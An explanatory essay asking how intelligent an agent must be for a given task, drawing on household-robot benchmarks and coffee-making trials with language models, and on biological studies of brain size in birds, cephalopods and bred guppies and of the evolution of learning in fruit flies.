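# How intelligent an AI system must be for the task it is given

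## What does it mean to ask how intelligent an agent must be?

In artificial intelligence and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Ants, people, chess programs and robots are all agents. An agent's environment is whatever it acts in, including other agents. A task is a result that somebody wants the agent to bring about in that environment or, for an animal, one its survival depends on. People discussing AI usually ask how intelligent an agent is, or when it will match a person. One can also start with the task and ask how intelligent an agent must be to do it, as engineers routinely do. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement from a company that makes control software for robots, describes developers as needing "models intelligent enough to perform the task at hand".

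Capability, meaning what an agent can reliably do, is easier to work with than intelligence. The capability requirement of a task is the least capability with which an agent does the task at an accepted failure rate. Researchers estimate capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, though an agent may do better or worse in use than on the test. Many current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write code and draw up plans. The most capable AI models available at a given time are called frontier models. For animals, the closest equivalent to the description of a task is the ecological niche, which is the set of conditions, food, dangers and rivals that a species lives with.

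### Three separate claims

Someone who says that a job does not need human-level intelligence may mean that the task's minimum requirement is lower than people assume. They may also mean that different tasks need different abilities, such as a steady grip or a long memory, and that no amount of memory makes up for a weak grip. A bolder claim is that an agent does not need to reach any overall level of intelligence.

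The bold claim does not follow from the other two. Suppose that abilities always rose together, so that any agent good at grasping was also good at remembering, talking and algebra. Tasks would still have minimum requirements, and these would still differ in kind, but in practice only agents above a certain overall level could do the harder jobs. Whether abilities do rise together is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between people, animals and machines. Several mixtures of ability may also be just enough for the same job. For example, a robot with a poor camera can sometimes compensate by reasoning about what a blurred object must be.

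Tests on robots provide direct evidence that requirements differ in kind. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) scored simulated household robots on five abilities: discovering what needs doing, inferring what a user wants, handling objects, recovering from failures, and coping with disturbances, such as a person moving the coffee machine while the robot pours beans into it. InternVLA-A1.5, a model that learned its movements from demonstrations, scored 44.2 on disturbances and 0.7 on discovery. An agent that ran on Google's frontier model Gemini 4 Argon and wrote its own control programs scored 25.0 on disturbances and 36.5 on discovery. The Gemini agent had a much higher average, 39.7 to 18.0, but InternVLA-A1.5 was still the better choice for steady work amid disturbances.

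Human intuition is a poor guide to such differences. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) names folding a single towel, not doing a backflip, as one of the trickiest tasks robots have taken on.

### A thermostat and a robot that makes coffee

At least one useful task requires almost no intelligence. A thermostat is about the least capable thing that anyone would call an agent. It senses only the temperature of a room and decides only whether the heating should be on or off. A rule such as "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" does the job for years.

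Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is much harder. According to *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. Assembly Magazine reports that he also challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew one. A prediction-market question on whether any robot will pass this coffee test by the end of 2028 lists the steps: the robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen, identifies the tools and ingredients, and prepares the coffee.

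Much of the difficulty for Wozniak's robot is that the house is unfamiliar. A vending machine can make coffee with almost no intelligence because its makers have fixed where everything is. TechSpot describes a wheeled robot, Memo, that prepared an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, filling the coffee holder and tamping the grounds with its pincers. Memo started at the countertop, whereas Wozniak's robot has to start at the front door of a house it has never seen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) draws the same contrast between workplaces and homes. Engineers can design a factory around its robots and then keep it stable, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture.

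The robot company Figure has tested how its humanoids handle this variety. It sent them into 30 homes they had never seen to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that, by the company's own count, the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%.

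How intelligent an agent must be also depends on its body, sensors and tools. In an informal experiment described in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* (philh, 2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave directions from photographs, and the blogger philh carried them out in a London flat. This spared the model the hardest physical parts of the task, but it still needed help. It mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa for instant coffee. The kitchen had a real kettle, on a counter that the model never saw and never asked to see. A person looks round a room without having to decide to, but an agent that sees only the photographs it requests has to think of requesting them, so its limited sensors made the task require more planning.

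Readers who repeated the exercise got mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro passed without real mistakes in a smaller and tidier flat, and GPT 5.5 took six minutes with one arguable slip. Another reader reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly. In one exchange, the model misdiagnosed an espresso machine as broken after directing the person to the wrong button. These were single trials in different kitchens, with helpers who varied in patience, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that some models that have since been overtaken could already handle the rest of the coffee test when a person did the physical work.

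How intelligent an agent must be also depends on the failure rate people will tolerate. philh let the model keep trying until the coffee was made, and it succeeded. One commenter counted three mistakes from which it could not have recovered alone, and thought a robot butler that typically made even one of them would be unemployable. The same performance therefore passed under one standard and failed under the other. Commercial standards vary as well. Rivière and Denain set the bar for picking items in a warehouse at over 99% reliability, but expect that a home robot would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

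Small failure rates add up over a long task. If making coffee takes ten steps, and a robot independently gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all ten in about 60% of attempts (0.95 to the tenth power). To succeed in 99% of attempts, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Gunz cites a strict version of Wozniak's test that requires a robot to succeed in three unfamiliar homes with no mistakes. The median expert forecast for passing it is 2034. A robot that succeeded in 56% of homes would pass this version about 18% of the time. To pass it 90% of the time, it would need to succeed in nearly 97% of homes.

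The same effect probably explains part of a gap that Mao and colleagues found. Their best agent averaged 48.5 on the five abilities taken separately, but its progress score fell to 15.4 in open-ended situations such as hosting guests, where it needed all of them in turn. Execution errors often left agents retrying one subtask until time ran out.

For this reason, a single success is weak evidence that a robot meets a requirement. In December 2026 the founder of Tau Robotics published a video of a humanoid cooking him a burger from start to finish. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes the video as one continuous take, sped up fourfold. That goes beyond the fragments of cooking that Rivière and Denain had found in February. But a company chooses which takes to publish, and one video doesn't show how often the robot fails.

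### Simon's ant

A simple agent can sometimes handle a complicated environment. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated this with an ant in "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant is walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It angles up a steep ridge of sand, goes round a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Simon sketches the path and shows it, unlabeled, to a friend, who might take it for the track of an expert skier or of a boat sailing upwind between shoals, or for a student's search for a proof in geometry.

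The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe because, Simon argued, the beach is irregular. The ant has a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. A machine of the same size, with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, might well leave a similar track. Simon offered this as a hypothesis that experiments could test by checking whether simple properties alone account for the ant's behaviour.

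He then proposed the same of human beings, but he limited the claim to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Treating memory this way is a large concession, because most of what separates an expert from a beginner is stored knowledge, and anyone building a machine to do the expert's work has to put that knowledge somewhere.

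Simon also remarks that it is easy to trap the ant into deep detours. Its few rules suffice because the obstacles on a beach come in a few kinds and a wrong turn only adds some walking. A coffee robot could get through many unfamiliar kitchens with the rule "open the next cupboard until the coffee turns up", but no equally simple rule will work for deciding how hard to grip a glass. Consistent with this, Rivière and Denain's survey found that autonomous robots work where the environment is controlled or forgiving. For example, a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

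### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

Simon's argument gives the ant little intelligence but still locates that intelligence inside the ant. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence does not belong to the agent alone. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a property like fragility, which a glass has even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if somebody struck it. Barack and Jaegle then ask what has the disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, are disposed to light any bulb that somebody screws in, but no single part or pair of parts has that disposition.

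Barack and Jaegle test whether a system has a disposition by supplying the trigger and seeing whether the response follows. If it doesn't, and nothing outside has interfered, then either the disposition was never there or someone has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. They apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has to walk from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He turns more or less at random, but the regular street grid eventually gets him there. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives far more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and, with no grid or notebook, cannot find his way back to his car. The men have much the same minds but differ widely in their ability to navigate, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that this ability belongs to the man together with his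 notebook or his city.

Barack and Jaegle consider an obvious objection, that the intelligence is Otto's and the street grid merely lets him use it. Similarly, a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They answer that the system includes what an agent needs for a particular kind of task, but not what it needs for every kind, such as air to breathe. This is the weakest step in the paper, because a street grid helps with delivering parcels and meeting friends as well as with finding museums. Barack and Jaegle also concede that their conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient in every case.

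A walk still requires some level of capability whether we count the walker's notebook as part of the intelligent system or only as an aid to it. In either case, we can't say how good a memory he needs until we know whether he may carry the notebook, how regular the streets are, and how long he may take.

Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence is always relative to particular tasks, and that one cannot rank agents from different contexts on a single scale. They compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes better tools with less effort and would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test, but he would do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world rewards. By the same reasoning, they hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense of an ability to do tasks in general, though they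 do not think it fruitless to build agents that do many tasks.

### Tasks that nobody has listed in advance

Many people would object that this leaves out what intelligence is for, which is handling tasks that nobody has worked out beforehand, as an engineer has for a thermostat. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about 70 definitions, many of which involve novelty. The psychologist Walter Bingham, for example, defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". Legg and Hutter's own definition, which they have also turned into a formal measure, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The collection also includes a definition that ties intelligence to a particular setting. The psychologist Anne Anastasi defined it as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance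 "within a particular culture".

On Barack and Jaegle's account, the question "how intelligent must an agent be?" is incomplete until somebody names the task and the setting. It then becomes an engineering problem, with a different answer for each task and setting. Legg and Hutter's definition allows comparisons of agents across settings, but that doesn't mean every task requires a particular level on their scale. A thermostat would score near the bottom for breadth but could still keep a room warm.

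The two views differ on jobs whose tasks nobody can fully list. Working in an unfamiliar kitchen is only partly such a job, because kitchens vary within limits and a developer can sample them, as Figure did when it tried its robots in 30 homes. A household assistant that must deal with whatever comes up faces problems without such limits. Its job requires the ability to handle new problems, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that an agent need not reach any overall level of intelligence.

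## Do harder environments call for bigger brains?

Animals offer evidence on how much intelligence a way of life requires. Brains use a lot of energy, so a species should not keep a larger one than its niche justifies. If harsh, changeable places require more intelligence than mild ones, the animals living there should have larger brains. This is only partly true of birds. Many species that stay in the far north all year have large brains for their size, but others that survive the same winters have some of the smallest.

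The most obvious drawback of a large brain is the energy it uses. A human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's mass but uses up to 20% of its resting energy, according to *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025). The share is over 10% in other primates and about 8% in mice. A large brain also takes time to grow. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, note that large-brained birds typically need long and demanding parental care, which limits how many young they can raise.

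*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of brain evolution that includes these costs. The model assumes that an animal should have "the smallest brain possible that allows it to thrive", and that a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the animal survive or leave more offspring.

The smallest brain that lets an animal thrive resembles a capability requirement, but it may be larger than the smallest that lets it survive. An animal gains B(s) offspring from a brain of size s and forgoes C(s) offspring by growing and feeding it. Natural selection favours sizes at which B(s) − C(s) peaks, where a slight increase in size would add as much to C(s) as to B(s). A hard environment may raise B(s), because there are more problems to solve, but it may also raise C(s), because food is short.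 B(s) − C(s) can also have more than one peak, in which case the same environment can favour two different brain sizes.

### Measuring a brain against its body

Mammal brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to several kilograms in the sperm whale, but nobody thinks intelligence varies as widely. Much of the difference comes from body size, so biologists usually work with relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what they would expect for an animal's body size. To compute it, they plot the logarithm of brain size against the logarithm of body size for many species, fit a line, and measure how far above or below the line a species falls.

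Fristoe and Botero fitted their line to 2,062 bird species, adjusted for the resemblance between close relatives, and got a slope of about 0.59. At that slope, a bird ten times as heavy as another should have a brain about 3.9 times as large. If the line predicts a two-gram brain and the bird's brain weighs three grams, its relative brain size is the logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.18.

Whether a species' brain counts as large for its body depends on the shape of the line used to predict brain size. Venditti, Baker and Barton showed in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024) that a curve fits 1,504 mammal species better than a set of straight lines, because brain size rises less and less steeply as bodies get larger. Baker, Barton and Venditti found much the same curve across 4,679 species, from bees to whales, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary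 metaphenomenon* (2025). For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve predicts about 7. The whale's brain actually weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is a third less than the straight line predicts and slightly more than the curve predicts. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of the factors biologists have linked to relative brain size may be side effects of body size.

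*Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* (2019) raises a different problem. When a way of life enlarges both brain and body, subtracting the brain size expected for the body can hide or distort the effect on the brain. In the comparative studies the paper covers, the proposed causes of large brains correlate almost as strongly with body size (0.38 on average) as with brain size (0.40).

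The raw measurements are also unreliable. In *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) compared published brain sizes for more than 1,000 bird species. In the worst case, the maroon-bellied parakeet, the lowest and highest estimates were so far apart that 159 other species fell between them.

Relative brain size might be a poor measure of cognition even if it could be measured perfectly. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025), a review, calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial". In a comparison of 39 species of carnivorous mammal, relative brain size predicted success at solving problems. In primates, however, absolute brain volume was associated with better performance on tests of self-control.

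Some researchers prefer to count neurons. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (2024), parrot and songbird brains contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, which may help explain how crows use tools. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) describes the number of neurons in the pallium, the region that contains the cerebral cortex in mammals, as the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity in vertebrates. By this measure the minke whale falls between monkeys and great apes, with about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla.

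*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) argues that the correlation between neuron count and cognitive performance is too noisy to infer a species' behaviour from its count, especially when comparing distant relatives. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) objects to treating either brain volume or neuron number as general computing capacity, as if thinking were separate from sensing and moving. Neuron counts do correct the old tendency to underrate birds because their brains are small. But the large comparisons of bird species still use brain size, so their results are better evidence of how large a brain a bird's niche can support than of how well the bird thinks.

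### Two ways to get through a northern winter

In biology, the cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that changeable environments favour large brains. An animal that learns, remembers and innovates can switch foods or feeding sites when conditions change, so it should survive more bad periods.

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested whether birds in more variable environments have larger brains, using data on 1,217 species. They measured brain volume by filling the skulls of 4,744 museum specimens with lead shot, and used 15 years of satellite data to estimate how much plant growth in each species' range varied between seasons and between years. Among birds that stay in one region all year, relative brain size rose with both kinds of variation and with the length of snow cover. These links held after they allowed for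 diet, habitat, social life and how long young birds take to develop.

The link was weak, however. The model explained 87% of the variation in brain size, but nearly all of that came from body size, and the environment accounted for only 4%. Its share was larger in some groups, reaching 44% in owls. Sayol and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the large brains came first, and that only birds that already had them could settle in seasonal regions.

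The Galliformes, the order that includes grouse, did not fit the pattern. Sayol and colleagues guessed that these birds rely on specialised adaptations, such as the ability to live on conifer needles, instead of flexible behaviour. Fristoe and Botero tested whether such exceptions were noise. They sorted 1,280 non-migratory species with known brain sizes into six climate regions, from warm and stable to cold, variable and unpredictable. They then compared the brain sizes in each region with those in 10,000 random draws of the same number of species from the whole sample.

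In most of the world, relative brain sizes clustered around a single middle value. In the coldest and most variable regions, large and small brains were both more common than expected by chance, and medium ones were almost absent.

The large-brained group is more numerous and includes crows, owls and woodpeckers. Many northern birds with large brains get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of feeding. Grouse live on buds, twigs and needles, which are poor food but available in any weather. Digesting them takes a large gut, which, like a large brain, uses a lot of energy. In the worldwide sample, the share of this coarse plant matter in small-brained birds' diets ranged from none to almost all, while large-brained birds ate little of it. In the coldest regions, nearly all the small-brained species could live on it.

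These northern small-brained birds also have large bodies, which help them keep warm and go without food. They lay many eggs a year, so their numbers can recover after a winter that kills many of them. Small-brained species that breed slowly are common in the tropics but disappear towards the poles.

Birds can therefore survive the same winter in at least two ways, which require quite different levels of cognition. A bird that lives on hidden seeds has to remember where it put them, whereas a grouse only has to find a tree. How intelligent a bird must be to spend the winter in the Arctic also depends on what it can digest, how large it is and how fast it breeds.

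Fristoe and Botero suggest that medium-sized brains are missing between the two clusters because they are too small to solve the problems of winter, yet use too much energy to leave enough for a big gut and many eggs. If so, a slightly larger brain would handicap a grouse, even though a much larger one serves an owl well. More cognitive ability would then help only if the increase were large enough.

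Migratory birds support the idea that winter is responsible. Fristoe and Botero looked at 623 migratory species. Those that breed in the far north but leave before the cold arrives have brain sizes that form a single cluster, with no gap in the middle.

Other parts of the case are less secure. The egg data covered only 272 species, and the limit that a large brain seems to place on eating coarse plants narrowly missed statistical significance when Fristoe and Botero fitted their line in a simpler way. The random draws treat each species as a separate case, but grouse are close relatives and may all have inherited small brains from one ancestor, so a dozen grouse species shouldn't count as a dozen independent successes. The straight line also tends to make large animals' brains look small for their body size, and the small-brained northern birds are large. But the true relationship curves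 only slightly over the range of sizes found in land birds, so the curve probably can't account for two separate clusters.

### How birds feed, grow up and live together

Climate is only one part of a niche. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 species by diet, feeding method, migration, social life and development. Brain size varied with how a bird gets its food, but not with what it eats. Birds that pick food from bark and leaves had larger brains than those that catch insects in flight, perhaps because picking and handling food takes more complicated movements. Species whose chicks hatch well developed, as ducklings do, had smaller brains than species whose chicks hatch helpless and depend on their parents for longer.

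Hardie and Cooney also tested the social brain hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolve mainly because of the demands of social life, but they did not find support for it. Birds with long-lasting bonds between partners had brains no larger than those of solitary species, and birds with weak bonds had smaller ones. The test has an obvious gap, since it measured bonds between breeding partners but not life in flocks. Species that defend a territory all year did have larger brains, which might reflect the need to remember rivals and boundaries.

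All these effects were small. Feeding method and development each explained only about 1% of the variation in relative brain size. The pattern also varied between groups, and in three of the 13 that Hardie and Cooney examined separately, no factor had a detectable effect. Across all birds, they found no effect of migration, whereas Sayol and colleagues had found smaller brains in migrants, and the smallest in those that travel farthest.

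Choices made during the analysis can produce such conflicts, as Hooper and colleagues showed with 59 species of crows and their relatives. They detected no link between brain size and environmental variation when they measured variation by temperature. A link appeared when they switched to the satellite-based measures from Sayol and colleagues, which were available for 46 of the species. It lost statistical significance when they counted partly migratory species as residents, but the estimated effect hardly changed. The conflicts therefore arise partly because researchers read too much into whether a result from a small sample falls just inside or just outside the usual significance threshold.

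Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a useful comparison because they have large brains but mostly live alone and die young. Basava and colleagues compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live on or near the sea floor than in those that live in open water. This difference was about two-thirds as strong as the effect of body size. Species from shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Social species did not tend to have larger brains, and may even have smaller ones.

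Basava and colleagues describe the shallow sea floor as both complicated and rich in food. This suggests that a habitat can be "harder" in two ways, which can have opposite effects on brain size. Complexity gives an animal more to gain from learning, but scarce food makes a large brain harder to feed. The large-brained birds of the north face a harsh climate, but they too depend on high-quality food.

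Social life may still matter in some groups. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) reports larger brains in the more social of two wild populations of one fish species, though two populations can differ in other ways, such as how many predators they face. Basava and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis, based mostly on studies of mammals and birds, that found a positive link between sociality and cognition overall.

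### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't isolate what a larger brain does, because species differ in many other ways. A team in Sweden therefore bred guppies, small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The team had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they let each pair breed first. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs. In each, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest.

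After only two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9% larger than in the small-brained lines, while body size was the same. By the fifth generation, the gap had grown to 15.4%, and neuron counts differed by 11.9%.

Part of the gap came from brains shrinking in the small-brained line. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, compared the third generation with the original stock. Large-brained males had brains 3.9% heavier than the original males', and small-brained males had brains 8.1% lighter. Only one of the genes active in the front part of the brain clearly differed in activity between large-brained and small-brained adults, which suggests that the genetics are fairly simple. Guppies evidently had enough inherited variation to evolve larger brains within a few generations. They had not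 already done so, which hints that the drawbacks of larger brains were holding brain size down.

The team found several such drawbacks. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) report in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* that large-brained lines had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males. The fish did not make up for this by eating more or digesting better. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks but reached the same adult size, while males showed no delay. Large-brained fish also had fewer offspring.

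In the first test of learning, each female saw a card with two symbols at one end of her tank and a card with four at the other. Food always came with the same number. The researchers then took the food away and noted which card she swam to first. Large-brained females did better. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, biologists who had earlier criticised comparative studies of brain size, argued in 2013 that the result could have other explanations. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied to each of their points in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

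Healy and Rowe suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so could not learn, or that large-brained fish were hungrier and tried harder. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish had no other food, that all of them ate every day, and that a separate test of 24 females found no difference in readiness to feed. Healy and Rowe also wondered whether large-brained fish preferred the card with four symbols, but untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference.

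Another objection was that the symbols changed size between training and testing. This is a standard way to check that fish respond to number instead of size, and Kotrschal and colleagues pointed out that any confusion it caused could explain finding no difference between large-brained and small-brained fish, but not the difference they found. Finally, Healy and Rowe proposed that large-brained fish might notice visual symbols more easily, while small-brained fish relied on smell. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the parts of the brain keep the same proportions in both lines, so there is no reason to expect the two lines to rely on different senses.

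The reply about feeding is convincing, but the one about vision is less so, because a brain that is larger in every part also has a larger visual region, and the large-brained fish may have seen the cards better. Other kinds of test help more here. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female.

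In the most natural test, Kotrschal and colleagues put 800 adult guppies, evenly divided by sex and brain size, into each of six artificial streams. Six weeks later they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild, to each stream. When the experiment ended 13 weeks after that, 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to the survival of males, with 38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained ones still alive. Large-brained males are also more colourful, which may have made them easier for the cichlids to spot and cancelled any advantage from their brains.

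This is good evidence that the benefits of a larger brain can outweigh its drawbacks in some conditions, but the experiment left out most of the drawbacks. The researchers gave the fish nearly as much food as they could eat, so a larger brain's energy needs did them little harm. All the guppies were adults at the start, so slow early growth and small families did not put the large-brained lines at a disadvantage.

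The drawbacks of a larger brain may also depend on which part grows. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025) describes newer guppy lines that researchers bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Shoals of these fish decide faster when a model predator threatens them, and nobody has reported that they have smaller guts or fewer offspring.

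In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) looked for a more demanding kind of intelligence. They trained 96 female fish from the original large-brained and small-brained lines to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach food. Once the fish had learned which colour led to food, the researchers switched it, and they did this ten times. An animal that works out that the colours keep switching should adjust faster each time, but both groups got worse. By the end of the last reversal, the small-brained fish chose correctly 63% of the time and the large-brained fish 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

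The fish with larger brains did learn faster within each reversal. But in nine of the ten reversals, they also made more mistakes on the first trial after the switch. Boussard and colleagues interpret this as better memory of the previously rewarded colour, which would lead the fish to choose the wrong disc when the rule changed.

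## When is the ability to learn worth its cost?

The guppies' mistakes after each colour switch suggest that remembering what worked last time helps only if it will work again. An animal with an inherited habit avoids the effort of learning, and if the habit is nearly always right, the animal loses little by never adjusting it. Some tasks that a learner does well may therefore not require learning.

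### How much an animal can gain from experience

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning is most useful for things that change between generations but stay regular within one. Suppose that oranges are the better place for a fly to lay its eggs in some years, and pineapples in others. No inherited preference can be right every year, but a fly that tastes both fruits once will know which is better for the rest of its short life. But more change can make learning less useful. If the better fruit changed every hour, the fly's knowledge would be out of date by the time it laid its eggs. *On the Evolution of Learning* points out that there is nothing to learn in a completely unpredictable world, because the past offers no information about the future.

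Stephens later developed a model with Aimee Dunlap, which Hollis and Guillette (2011), in *Associative Learning in Insects*, explain. It compares two quantities. One is f, the share of occasions on which a fixed habit is right. The other is r, the probability that experience points to the right action. If learning costs nothing, it should evolve when r is greater than f. If it has a cost c, expressed as the share of right choices that would make up for it, learning pays only when

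r − c > f

For example, suppose that an animal that learns from experience picks the right fruit 90% of the time, but that learning sets it back by the equivalent of ten right choices in every hundred. It then does as well as an animal that is right 80% of the time without having to learn. Learning is worthwhile if a fixed habit would be right 60% of the time. If one fruit is better in most years and the habit is right 85% of the time, learning isn't worthwhile, even though the learner would still choose correctly more often.

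Learning isn't worth its cost at either extreme. If the same action is always best, f is 1 and r cannot exceed it. If chance alone decides which of two options is better, f and r are both 0.5, so the learner does no better.

Whether learning is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a right choice is worth V more than a wrong one, and the animal makes n such choices, it gains nV(r − f) from learning, which must exceed the total cost C. Short-lived animals make few choices, and their mistakes can do serious harm. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) gives the example of fruit flies that prefer, without any experience, to lay eggs on fruit containing limonene, a compound in citrus, which helps protect their offspring from parasitic wasps. A fly that had to learn this preference by trial and error would lose offspring in the process.

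### Evolving flies under different rules

Comparing wild species is a poor way to test the model. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons rest on assumptions about the species' evolutionary past that are often impossible to check. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) instead let fruit flies evolve under controlled conditions.

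Dunlap and Stephens adapted a method from Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki. Flies first taste two foods, one made bitter with quinine. They later choose where to lay their eggs, and the researchers breed the next generation from the eggs laid in the right place. Dunlap and Stephens varied how consistently the same choice was right from one generation to the next, and how reliably the bitter taste indicated the right choice.

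*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap's doctoral thesis (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations these two variables together determined which populations evolved to learn and which evolved not to. According to Hollis and Guillette, learning emerged only where experience was more reliable than a fixed choice. This matches the model's prediction for the case without costs, so it is good evidence that animals evolve according to how r compares with f, but it is not evidence of how large c is.

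In a second experiment, Dunlap varied the reliability of smells and colours separately, in every combination. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which smells had been reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse was true where colours had been reliable. The flies had evolved to learn from particular signals, not just to learn more or less. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) describes a similar bias in rats, which easily associate stomach illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound.

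According to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, the group lost its evolved fly populations when the laboratory shut during the pandemic, so any follow-up will need new flies.

### What better learning costs a fly

Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews experiments in which Mery and Kawecki bred flies to be better learners. In each generation, flies spent three hours with two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. One of the jellies also contained quinine, which tastes bitter. The researchers then replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine, and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour every generation, so a fixed preference for one flavour was right only half the time, whereas avoiding the flavour that had been bitter was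 right every time.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations all the selected populations showed it. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had made learning faster rather than creating the ability to learn. Selection also made memories last longer. Selected flies still avoided the bitter flavour after three hours, whereas unselected flies lost most of their response within one hour.

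The selected flies were also better at associating a smell with violent shaking, although nobody had bred them for that. Both tests relied on smell, so this improvement is compatible with Dunlap's finding that learning about smells and learning about colours can evolve separately.

To look for disadvantages of better learning, Mery and Kawecki put a fixed number of eggs from each population into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain, and so little food that fewer than half the larvae reached adulthood. Flies from unselected populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the better-learning populations made up only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation. The better learners have this disadvantage as larvae, before they are old enough to benefit from choosing a good place to lay eggs.

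Better learners also had shorter lifespans, by 15% in females and 10% in males. Kawecki considers this less important, because wild flies rarely live long enough to age. When food was plentiful, the better learners survived to adulthood as often as other flies, grew as large and laid as many eggs while young.

The same trade-offs appeared when researchers bred flies for the other trait. Flies that evolved to grow on very poor food became worse learners. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) reports that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Because the trade-offs appeared in both directions, they are unlikely to be accidents of one breeding programme. They were also fairly specific, since better learning did not weaken the flies' resistance to parasitic wasps.

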